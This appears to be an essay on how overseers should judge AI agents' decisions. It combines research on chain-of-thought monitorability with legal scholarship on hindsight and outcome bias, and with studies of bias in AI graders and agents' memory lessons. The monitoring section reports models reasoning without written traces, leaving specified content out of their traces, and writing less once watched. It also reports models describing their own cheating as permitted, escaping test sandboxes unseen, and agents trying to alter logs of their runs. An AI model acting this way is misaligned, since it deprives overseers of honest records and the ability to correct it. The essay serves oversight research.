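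A damaging reasoning trace deserves more weight than a flattering one. Courts similarly admit some out-of-court statements because they went against the speaker's interests. That reason for trust is weaker for a model, which has no money or liberty to lose. But if an agent writes "this may be cheating" before it goes ahead, the overseer still learns something that the agent's actions alone might not reveal.

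### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A year later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

The most striking result is in mathematics that models do without writing down any working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it had solved problems that would take the student about six minutes. These times measure how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model took.

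This shows what a model can do without writing, not what it does when it is free to write. But it matters for cases like the database. A person needs only a few seconds to think that somebody may read old orders once a year, at tax time. If that thought is missing from an agent's trace, the agent may never have had it, or may have considered and dismissed it without writing it down. Such gaps were always ambiguous, and they become more so as the model gets better at working without notes. Doctors are taught that what isn't in the notes didn't happen, but an overseer can't assume that about a model's thinking.

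OpenAI's own researchers have looked for the causes. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured how well models reason without a trace, and how well they can control what goes into one. Reasoning without a trace improved with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model before it learns to act as an assistant. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average, over N words or word fragments w, of

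−log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

A model has low perplexity when it gives high probability to each word that actually comes next. Developers pursue low perplexity in nearly all their early training, so unwritten reasoning seems to improve as models improve generally. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. Wang, Low and colleagues call measures of unwritten reasoning and of control over the trace imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but they expect traces to become less useful to monitors as models grow more intelligent.

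That could happen quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The figures come from a single test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, so they may not hold for other text. Architecture adds to the effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes the next word.

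Models' control over their reasoning traces has changed too. In March 2026 OpenAI tested models on more than 13,000 tasks that came with instructions for the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words, and the models mostly couldn't comply. By December, according to 凤凰网, AISI found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

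Some models also seem to notice when their reasoning is being read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was present. As with the doctor and the insurer, the reasoning a model writes in a test may therefore differ from what it writes in ordinary work.

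*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that rewarding traces for looking good in training can make them less informative about how the model reached its decision. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has therefore committed not to optimise the traces of its leading models directly. The warning is a reason not to use step scores as a training reward, but a much weaker reason not to read traces when deciding whether to trust a particular run.

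*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tries a different reward, for traces that tell a reader more about what the model will do. With x for the task, z for the trace and y for the output, the quantity to increase is

I(z; y | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, z)

where H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a reader who knows only the task thinks a deletion is as likely as not, which is one bit of uncertainty. After reading the trace, the reader puts it at 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits, so the trace was worth 0.53. Two of the authors, Bakker and Anwar, report that this training improved monitoring in all three models whose traces had earlier become less informative. It needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to please one.

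However, a trace can predict a decision well and still misstate the reason for it. The loan model's remark about disposable income strongly predicted that it would refuse the teacher. The paper also reports gains in faithfulness, but says that nobody yet knows how well they survive further training.

### A witness nobody can cross-examine

As a document, a trace has advantages over most evidence in a negligence trial. The model writes it before the outcome is known, so nobody has to reconstruct it from memory years later. The text is also complete, as long as the overseer has the original rather than the summary that some developers show to customers.

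A model's written reasons also lack the protections courts attach to testimony. A witness swears to tell the truth, risks prosecution for lying, and has to answer questions from the other side's lawyer. An overseer can question a model afterwards, but has to treat the answers as cautiously as the PocketOS agent's confession. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they said it was wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged what they had done, they often described it as permitted, according to The Decoder.

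O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. But an overseer can partly make up for the lack of cross-examination by testing a stated reason with the same reruns that show how much a careless step mattered.

Suppose the agent deletes the database in 18 of 20 reruns, each time writing that the database has had no new records for fourteen months. The overseer then adds a record from yesterday and runs the agent again. If the deletions drop to two in 20, the stated reason affected the decision, and if they stay at 18, it did not. The overseer can also change something the agent never mentioned, such as the storage bill. If cutting the bill from $900 a month to $9 reduces the deletions to five in 20, cost was an unstated reason for the decision. These checks apply the hint test and the nationality test to a single decision.

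Such reruns show what the model tends to do, which is good evidence about the original run but not proof. They also depend on the agent believing the copy is real, and in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Agreement between runs doesn't make the reasoning sound either. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* that many traces can agree because they share a misconception.

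Shukla and colleagues propose a finer test, in which a tester edits one step of a trace and has a model finish from there. In the face-mask problem, changing "6 masks a day" to "8 masks a day" should change the answer from 12 to 16. If the answer stays at 12, the step had no visible effect on it. The tester must write down the expected change beforehand, leave every other step alone, and average the results over several steps. Shukla and colleagues treat the result as evidence that the written steps support the answer, but do not claim to see the model's internal computation. They have described the method in detail but have not yet reported results.

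The other substitute is to check the log of what the agent did instead of the reasons it gave. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes an agent whose plausible answer earned at least 0.85 from two AI graders. The log showed that the agent had never opened the document on which the answer depended, and Flynt's automatic check gave the answer zero. Roughly the same kind of check exposed the problem in the census case, where the emails didn't fit the memo.

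The check works especially well for claims that something doesn't exist. If an agent reports that nobody wrote a review of an incident, Flynt's program checks whether the agent searched the places where a review would be. By default the search counts for 70% of the score and the answer for 30%, so a correct "no" without the search earns at most 0.3. Likewise, an agent that claimed "Nobody uses this database" without opening the access logs would fail, whatever it had written. The program also enforces a form of negligence law's ex ante standard. When a question asks what someone could have known on March 5, it tests whether the agent relied on a report from March 12.

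A person has to review the list of required checks in advance, which is easier for routine work than for a novel task. The log records only that the agent opened a file. The agent could read six months of access records, find that nobody had read the data, and still wrongly conclude that nobody will need it in the seventh month.

Actions alone are also becoming weaker evidence of what an agent is trying to do. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes (closed test environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their traces. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs, compared with under 15% of attempts for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the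 most complicated actions.

The agent must also be unable to alter the log. OpenAI has reported that some of its agents tried to alter the records of their own runs. In those cases the agents' written reasoning remained transparent, and the outside evaluator METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it.

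## Hindsight in court and how the law tries to correct it

Even when a trace is faithful and a log is unaltered, the person reviewing them usually knows how things turned out. The record of a database deletion, for example, is usually read only after the finance team finds its tax files missing. Jurors also know the outcome, because every negligence trial starts from an injury. They are supposed to judge the defendant ex ante, from what a careful person could have known beforehand, but experiments since the 1970s suggest that people do this badly.

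Hindsight bias makes an outcome look more predictable once people know it happened. Psychologists distinguish it from outcome bias, which makes a decision look better or worse because of its result, even when people know exactly what the decision-maker knew.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) is the classic demonstration of hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group was not told how it ended. Four other groups were each told a different ending, presented as true, though only one was. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account. The group told no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while the group told that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four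 events and four sets of students. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an ending as more likely when they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts readers considered relevant. The account mentions that British officers learned caution only after severe setbacks. Readers who believed the British had won rated this the most relevant fact, at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, but those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

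In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who had read an ending to answer as if they hadn't, and they still overestimated what they would have known. In a third, people who had read the ending overestimated what others had known without it. The third result is the most relevant to a negligence trial, because jurors have to decide what someone else could have foreseen.

Replications of the 1975 paper have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication database entry, lists a 2021 study of 890 people that found a clear effect and two later studies that did not. But the case for hindsight bias no longer depends on one paper. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review essay, cites reviews of 122 and 95 studies that found a small to medium effect.

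Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five studies in which students read about medical decisions and gambles and their outcomes. The students rated the decider's thinking, the decider's competence or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decider had had. In the best-known case, which Peters (1999) describes in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, a surgeon performed a heart bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision significantly higher when the operation succeeded than when it failed. The original experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 and again found that the outcome affected the ratings.

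In Learned Hand's formula, hindsight bias raises a juror's estimate of P, the probability of harm. Outcome bias can make the surgeon look careless even if the juror still puts P at 8%. A court that establishes P beyond dispute therefore addresses hindsight bias but not outcome bias.

### The Duluth drawbridge

The best-known test of hindsight in a negligence case is Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They based their scenario on a flood in Buffalo in January 1959, which Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* recounts. A freighter broke loose in the ice and tore a second ship from its dock. Both ships jammed against a bridge that nobody had raised in time, and the river backed up behind them.

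In the experiment, 76 Stanford students each watched a half-hour slide show with recorded voices. In the scenario, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay an operator during the winter, when no boats use the river. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and could raise the bridge if ice or debris began to dam the water. A flood would do $1 million of damage. By Hand's formula, the operator is worth the money if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10%, and the students' instructions included this rule.

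One group sat as a planning committee and decided before the winter whether the city should hire someone. Another sat as a jury after the city had hired nobody, a barge had lodged under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. A third group saw the same trial, but the judge warned them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. The same six witnesses gave practically the same testimony to all three groups.

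| Group | Favoured the operator, or held the city liable for not having one |
|---|---|
| Committee, before the winter | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Jurors, after the flood | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| Jurors, after the flood, with the warning | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

Across both juries, 56.9% of jurors found the city negligent for a choice that three-quarters of the committee members would have made. The warning made no significant difference.

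The committee was probably closer to the truth than the jurors. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or about 8% of them, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. If a flood needed both high water and something stuck under the bridge, the yearly chance was lower still. Kamin and Rachlinski are more cautious, noting that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised, in which case the jurors' estimates could be more accurate. Even so, under the law, defendants are supposed to be judged by what seemed reasonable beforehand.

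Among students who favoured having the operator, the committee members put the chance of a flood at 15.9% on average and the jurors at 17.8%. Among those against, the averages were 7.0% and 6.5%. Neither difference between committee members and jurors was significant. Kamin and Rachlinski think people may have decided whether the chance was above or below 10% and then picked a number to fit. If so, making jurors write down a probability would mostly record their verdict in another form.

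The participants were students who judged alone and heard nothing about the burden of proof, so real juries may be less harsh. Deliberation might not help much, though. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, the side with a majority on the first ballot usually wins, and in this experiment learning of the flood changed which side had the majority. Verdicts in easier cases are less sensitive to hindsight. In a study about a therapist with a potentially violent patient, 9% of people who heard nothing about later events found the therapist negligent. Among those who heard that the patient had become violent, 24% did, so most still cleared the therapist.

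### Doctors and judges

Hindsight affects experts too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which patients had been injured. Some reviewers were told that an injury was permanent, others that it was temporary. Peters reports that judgments that the care had been appropriate fell by 31% when the injury was permanent. In a 1988 study of doctors and medical students, 30% of those who did not know the correct diagnosis ranked it first among five possibilities. Of those who knew it, 50% said they would have ranked it first.

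The evidence on judges is more encouraging, although Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) found that federal magistrate judges who learned how an appeal had ended overestimated their ability to have predicted it. *Hindsight Evidence* describes a later study by the same team, in which 900 state and federal judges assessed whether the police had good enough grounds for a search. The judges gave the same answers whether or not they knew what the police had found. In another experiment, mock jurors and judges considered a railroad that kept running trains on a track that inspectors had declared hazardous. When the scenario included an accident, the share of mock jurors who condemned the railroad rose from 33% to 67%. Among judges the share rose from 15% to 25%, which was not statistically significant.

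Perhaps judges do better on searches because they can apply detailed case law, whereas they have much less guidance on reasonable care. Training in a subject doesn't seem to be enough, or the anaesthetists would have done better.

### When an accident is evidence

A juror still has reason to consider the accident, because people are right to change their minds when they get new evidence, and careless people have more accidents. *Hindsight Evidence* argues on these grounds that courts exclude evidence of outcomes too often.

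One of its examples is *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), in which a police officer shot a driver, Ronald Sherrod. The officer testified that Sherrod had made a quick movement into his coat, as if to reach for a weapon. A search found no weapon. A federal appeals court held that the jury should not have heard that Sherrod was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. The dissenting judges replied that this evidence helped the jury decide what kind of movement Sherrod had made and whether to believe the officer. They seem to have been right, because the absence of a weapon makes it less likely that the officer saw such a movement, even though it doesn't affect how an officer should respond to one.

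The same reasoning applies to carelessness. Suppose that 10% of the people who do some job are careless, that careless people have an accident 5% of the time, and that careful people have one 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 people, 1,000 are careless and have 50 accidents, while 9,000 are careful and have 90. Bayes' rule gives the share of accidents that involve a careless person:

P(careless | accident) = (0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 36%

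Hearing of the accident should raise a juror's estimate that the defendant was careless from 10% to 36%, and a juror who goes to 60% has overreacted. The plaintiff still loses at 36%, because carelessness has to be more likely than not. But if careful people had such accidents only 0.01% of the time, the probability of carelessness would be 98%. This is why *res ipsa loquitur* lets a jury infer carelessness from a sponge left inside a patient. The kind of harm can therefore matter more than its severity. A heart attack after surgery is worse than a forgotten sponge, but it is weaker evidence of carelessness because careful surgeons' patients have heart attacks too.

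Much of the experimental evidence doesn't show whether people are updating soundly or are biased. Fischhoff raised this problem himself, noting that someone who learns of another Gurkha victory may properly think such victories more likely. Kneer and Skoczeń tried to settle it in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, with ten experiments involving 2,043 people. Participants read about a strawberry farmer, Ms. Russel, who spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. In one version the river stays low, and in the other it floods the workers' lodgings and kills a man and his two children. People who read only the fatal version thought a flood had been more likely, and Ms. Russel more negligent, than people who read only the harmless version did. When other people compared two such farmers side by side, about 80% gave them practically the same probability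 of a flood. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that people don't think the outcome should count, so its effect on those who see only one version must be a mistake.

The conclusion is probably right, but the comparison doesn't quite prove it, because a perfectly rational reader could behave the same way. If she knows only that one farm flooded, she has some reason to think floods are common there, but if she sees two identical farms, one flooded and one dry, she has no reason to think one was at greater risk. Fischhoff's second experiment is better evidence of error, since learning an outcome can't justify a false belief about what you would have thought without knowing it.

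### How much a full record leaves for the outcome to show

A court rarely has only the accident to go on. In the example above, 10% was the chance of carelessness before anyone looked into the case. Witnesses and documents will raise or lower it, and the accident then counts for more or less:

| Probability of carelessness on the other evidence | After counting the accident as well |
|---|---|
| 50% | 83% |
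| 10% | 36% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0% | 0% |

The accident multiplies the odds of carelessness by five, the ratio of the two accident rates, whatever odds the court starts with. If those odds were very low, they are still low after the accident, and if the court is already certain of what the defendant did, the accident adds no information about that.

The jury then only has to decide whether that much care was enough, and the outcome has no bearing on this. *Hindsight Evidence* gives the example of a father who looks after his children's savings and bets half of them on black at roulette. Everyone knows he had a 52.6% chance of losing, so whether he won can't make the bet more or less prudent. Baron and Hershey's students also knew the risk of the operation and had all the surgeon's information, so the patient's death gave them no good reason to rate the surgeon lower.

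How complete the record has to be depends on how strongly the accident suggests carelessness. In a preliminary draft, *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, Pelled imagines an oil refinery that explodes 0.1% of the time if the company takes proper care and 20% of the time if it doesn't. After an explosion, the other evidence at trial suggests a 90% chance that the company took proper care. But an explosion is 200 times more likely without proper care, so taking it into account raises the probability of negligence from 10% to 96%. The company would need far stronger evidence of care to outweigh the explosion.

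Pelled also argues that courts should sometimes refuse to update even when updating is rational. A speed camera records one car at 66 miles per hour in a 65 zone. A second car has crashed, and an expert estimates from the brake marks that it too was doing 66. Both methods are equally accurate. Since faster cars crash more, a rational court will think the second driver was probably going faster than the first. In Pelled's model, the court weights each possible true level of care x by

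f(x̂ − x) × p(x)

where x̂ is the level it has measured, f describes the measurement errors, and p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level. The accident pulls the estimate towards less care. A driver who foresees this knows that after any crash the court will, on average, think she was driving faster than she was, so she may slow down more than safety requires.

Whether that is bad depends on how well precautions work. When they do little to prevent accidents, Pelled finds that uncertainty in court already makes people too cautious, and counting the accident against them makes this worse. When precautions are very effective, the same uncertainty tends to make people too lax, and counting the accident corrects this. So a court should probably count the explosion against the refinery but ignore the crash in a borderline speeding case. The model makes the demanding assumption that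 courts know how often their own evidence is wrong.

An overseer of an AI agent often knows more about what the agent did than a court knows about what a defendant did. If the log shows that the agent never opened the access logs or wrote to the owner, the loss of the tax records is no further evidence of how carefully it checked. The loss may show that brief checks are riskier than anyone had thought, which is a reason to change the instructions for the next deletion but not to lower the agent's grade for this one.

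### Warnings, arguments and alternative endings

The easiest remedy is to tell jurors about hindsight bias, but Kamin and Rachlinski's warning shows that this can achieve little. They note that people in earlier studies that reduced the bias had to write down reasons why things might have gone differently, while their own jurors only had to think about it.

Kneer and Skoczeń tested three other methods, using the farmer and a second story about a driver who speeds through an intersection. Having people estimate the probability before they learned the outcome helped only a little. Showing them both endings and then saying which one had happened worked much better, and so did an expert witness who put the chance of a flood at 5%. With either of these two methods, the outcome no longer had a significant effect on judgments of probability or negligence. More than half of the participants who heard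 the expert still gave a figure above 5%. People also still blamed the unlucky farmer somewhat more than the lucky one and wanted to punish her considerably more, as one would expect if outcome bias persists even when everyone agrees on the probability.

The expert's influence is also a danger, because this remedy depends on the expert's estimate being accurate. Jurors who rely on a figure of 5% will clear the farmer just as readily if the true figure was 25%.

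A defence lawyer can instead offer jurors an alternative story. In a 1998 experiment that *Hindsight Evidence* describes, 29% of people judging in foresight found a board's decision negligent, compared with 57% of those judging in hindsight. The hindsight figure was 37% when the defence lawyer's closing argument warned jurors that the plaintiff wanted to turn them into Monday-morning quarterbacks. But the lawyer in the Duluth trial with the warning also asked jurors to imagine a winter without a flood, and this did not help.

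In another study, mock jurors learned that an auditor found negligent could face a heavy fine or expulsion from the profession. This removed almost all of the outcome's effect, while an instruction to avoid hindsight did little. The result is hard to interpret, because the jurors may have thought more carefully or may have felt sorry for the auditor, in which case sympathy was offsetting hindsight bias.

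### Keeping evidence from the jury

A court can also split the trial, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent before they hear about the damage. Federal judges in northern Illinois tried this around 1960. Defendants won about a third of the ordinary trials and more than half of the split ones. In an experiment with mock juries, plaintiffs won on one causation issue in 85% of ordinary trials and 69% of split ones. Peters adds that plaintiffs who won in split trials got larger awards.

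These figures show that jurors respond to what they hear about injuries, but not which verdicts were correct. On the Bayesian argument, some of the lost verdicts may have been justified, because the type and extent of an injury can be evidence of negligence. Splitting a trial also doesn't fully hide the outcome, since jurors know that people sue only after something has gone wrong. According to Temple Law School, plaintiffs' lawyers complain that they would have to describe the Buffalo flood without mentioning the freighters or the ice. A bolder proposal is to have jurors say which choices would have been negligent before they learn which one the defendant made. That would suit a decision with a few clear options, such as whether to operate.

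If Duluth hires a winter operator after the flood, jurors may also take this as an admission that it should have had one all along. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops plaintiffs from using measures taken after an accident to prove negligence, but allows such evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. One reason for the rule is that people might otherwise put off making repairs. *Hindsight Evidence* notes that a repair can be informative if it reveals that the city already knew of the danger. But it may show only that the flood changed the city's mind. The rule doesn't keep jurors from hearing about the flood itself.

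The rule would be useful to people who review AI agents. After losing a database, a company will often require agents to get confirmation before deleting anything. A reviewer who later reads the old run with this requirement in mind can easily mark the agent down for violating it, even though it did not exist during that run.

### Standards fixed before the accident

Another way to keep hindsight from distorting the standard of care is to set the standard before anyone knows the outcome. A legislature or regulator can do this, and Rachlinski has proposed that courts also accept compliance with reliable customs of a trade. The Duluth experiment shows that the standard has to be specific. Its jurors had an exact threshold of 10%, fixed in advance, but hindsight still affected the verdict because they had to estimate the probability themselves. Under a rule that required an operator whenever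 the river rose above 15 feet, they would only have had to check the water level.

Peters is wary of such reforms because they mostly help defendants. Injured people already face obstacles in bringing claims, and many jurors distrust their motives. If these disadvantages roughly offset hindsight bias, correcting only the bias could make verdicts less accurate. He would first test changes that don't obviously favour one side, such as splitting trials, letting jurors take notes and having them discuss the facts before they vote. His position was fair in 1999, when hardly anyone had compared the sizes of these biases, though it requires strong evidence for any reform.

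Strict liability would remove the problem of hindsight, because the court would not have to judge whether the defendant took reasonable care. Some scholars have recommended using it more widely for this reason.

Deference to business judgment, as in the directors' cases, also leaves little room for a bad result to distort the ruling, but it lets some careless directors escape liability. The psychologist Hal Arkes and the law professor Cindy Schipani considered a similar good-faith standard for doctors, but recommended split trials instead. Shareholders can limit their losses from one board's carelessness by investing in many companies, but a patient can't spread the risk of an operation in the same way.

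## Outcome knowledge in AI graders and agents

An AI grader that reviews the deletion of a database, knowing that the finance team later found its tax files missing, is in much the same position as a juror who knows the outcome. The grader also learned from text written by people, who often judge in hindsight. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some of the models.

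Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, compared models with people directly. They repeated two of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments on legal responsibility with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro. In one experiment, each model estimated the chance of harm, learned that the story had ended either badly or harmlessly, and then rated the probability again, along with recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment. The size of the outcome's effect is

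d = (average rating after a bad ending − average rating after a harmless one) ÷ standard deviation

Among people, the largest effect was d = 0.83. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the outcome affected every rating, with d between 1.43 and 5.97. For Gemini Pro, it affected only the probability ratings, but the model gave 28 usable answers out of 100.

These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because d is the gap between average answers divided by their standard deviation, and models' answers vary less than people's. The average standard deviation was 0.88 for models and 1.62 for people, so a gap that gives a d of 0.83 among people would give about 1.5 among models. This could explain the smallest effects but not Claude 2.1's d of 5.77 on negligence.

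In the other experiment, the models read both endings before rating either. GPT-4 then rated negligence about the same in both cases, although it still rated the unlucky person as more blameworthy. Claude 2.1's effect size for negligence fell to d = 1.73, while Llama 2's effects mostly grew. All four models are long out of date. Almeida and colleagues also told the models to answer with only numbers, without reasoning, which few people would now ask of an AI grader.

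### Estimating a probability after learning the outcome

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested recent models on 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. If the database were one of these situations, a possible outcome would be that somebody needs the data within a year. Jhang put each situation to the models in four ways, using a fresh session each time:

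| Condition | What the model knows | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The situation | How likely the outcome is |
| Hindsight with an instruction | The situation and the outcome | What it would have predicted from the situation alone, setting the outcome aside |
| Hindsight without the instruction | The situation and the outcome | What it would have predicted |
| Confirmation | The situation and the outcome | How likely the outcome is, now that it has happened |

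The last condition checks whether the model uses the outcome when it should, so the right answer there is 100%. Jhang measures hindsight by averaging over the two outcomes:

b = ½ × [(H₁ − F₁) + (H₂ − F₂)]

F is the estimate in foresight and H is the estimate in hindsight. If learning the first outcome moved a model's estimate from 30% to 36%, and learning the second moved it from 60% to 62%, b would be 4 percentage points.

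When told to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two effort settings gave slightly lower estimates than in foresight. They may have overcorrected, but Jhang doesn't identify a cause and notes that the models could have seen these publicly available situations before.

Dropping the instruction raised the estimates by 3.93 points for Sonnet and 0.85 points for Gemini at high effort. The estimates made with the instruction were already below the foresight estimates, so Gemini's probably stayed below foresight without it, and Sonnet's ended at most about two points above. Fischhoff's students shifted by an average of 10.8 points, although on a different task.

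Jhang also tried asking for five weighted estimates instead of one. For Gemini at high effort, this raised b by about 4.5 points, even though people sometimes become more accurate by averaging several of their own guesses. An overseer who adds this step to a grading prompt should test whether it helps.

A single sentence about what happened gives a model fairly little hindsight. Jhang cites a study by Matsuura and colleagues (2026) in which models' judgments on clinical timelines shifted in ways consistent with hindsight when the models had seen future data. An incident report is more like those timelines because it describes the loss and what people discovered while investigating it.

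### Lessons an agent learns from bad luck

Some agents write lessons after a run and read them before later runs. A biased lesson can therefore affect every run that uses it, while a biased grade affects one run or one step of training. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a chance failure can produce a biased lesson.

Nakayashiki wrote 256 synthetic tasks, each with two tools that cost the same but differ in reliability. In a sample task, an agent has to export sales records. One tool has succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. The agent picks the first, which fails because a server is briefly unavailable. The choice was still good, and the same tool is the better one for the next run. Its record is now 202 out of 241, or 84%, while one more success would bring the other tool to only 146 out of 241, or 61%.

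A model then wrote a lesson from the failed run, using the instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents. For failures, the instructions are to think about why the run failed and how to prevent the failure next time. A new session of the same model received the lesson, the full record of both tools and the result of the last run, then chose a tool for the next run.

Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. It did so only 0.4% of the time when it read an irrelevant note in place of the lesson, and also 0.4% of the time when it read a lesson written from a successful run. All three groups knew that the last run had failed. When the last run had succeeded, the rate was 0.1% with either the matching lesson or the irrelevant note, so the effect of the lesson is

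(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The lesson had this effect only together with the reported failure. When agents read the same lesson after a successful run, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

The lessons could be sensible. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other before giving up. In the next session, the agent applied this advice to a new run in which nothing had failed yet, and started with the worse tool. The lesson could have stated its limits more clearly, but the agent also had the tools' records and ignored them.

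Some of these switches were defensible, because in half of the tasks an agent could reasonably suspect that the better tool had just broken. The effect in those tasks was 18.1 points. In the other half, where failures were independent one-off events according to the record, it was 4.2 points.

Good luck did much less damage. After the worse tool happened to succeed, agents chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. This is only mildly reassuring about careless deletions that turn out well, because Nakayashiki's agents could see hundreds of earlier runs that counted against the worse tool. An agent that deletes old databases will rarely have a comparable record of what its brief checks missed.

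Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. The first added three sentences asking the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known before the outcome, and to recommend something different only if it was not. This test is close to the ex ante standard of negligence law. Adding it lowered the average rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second change used the same instruction after successes and failures and told the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. It lowered the rate to 3.1%.

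The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading a lesson from a chance failure. Opus wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance". Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the worse tool about 5% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 3%. The other six models did so more often:

| Model | Original instructions | With the three sentences | Same instruction for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
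|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

The three sentences eliminated the problem in Gemini but barely helped Qwen, and neither change did much for Mistral. Nakayashiki tested the changes only on failures that revealed nothing new about the tools, and a writer that is allowed to change nothing might also overlook a tool that has broken.

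### Why these results differ

Gemini 3.8 Flash's probability estimates did not rise in Jhang's test, but lessons from bad luck misled it in one run out of eight. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed none of those lessons, but its estimates rose when Jhang dropped the instruction. Doing well on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on the other.

The tasks probably explain much of this. A model can recalculate a probability from the situation, and Jhang told it to do so. There is no comparable way to calculate blame, and people who agree on the probability still blame an unlucky person more, so a model that imitates people will do the same. ReasoningBank's instructions after a failure are written as if the agent could have prevented it, so a model that follows them will look for a fault even if there was none.

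None of these experiments measured how much knowing the outcome changes an AI grader's score for an agent's reasoning. An overseer can measure this fairly easily by making two copies of each of 100 deletion records, one ending with the finance team's loss and the other with nobody ever needing the data. The grader then scores every copy in a separate session. If the average score is 7.1 out of 10 with the harmless ending and 5.8 with the loss, the grader is taking off 1.3 points for something the agent did not know. If the difference is close to zero, the company probably doesn't need to hide outcomes from that grader.

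### A blinded review of the deletion

A judge can tell jurors to disregard something, but can't make them forget it. An overseer can start a new session with an AI grader that has never seen the outcome. For the database, the review could have three stages:

| Stage | What the grader sees | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the choice | The task, the company's rules on that day, what the agent had found so far, and a list of the records and people it could have consulted | Lists the checks it would require before a deletion |
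| 2. The decision | The reasoning trace and command log, up to the deletion | Grades each inference and the decision |
| 3. The outcome | The access logs the agent never opened, the owner's answer and the finance team's loss | Decides whether better checks would have saved the data |

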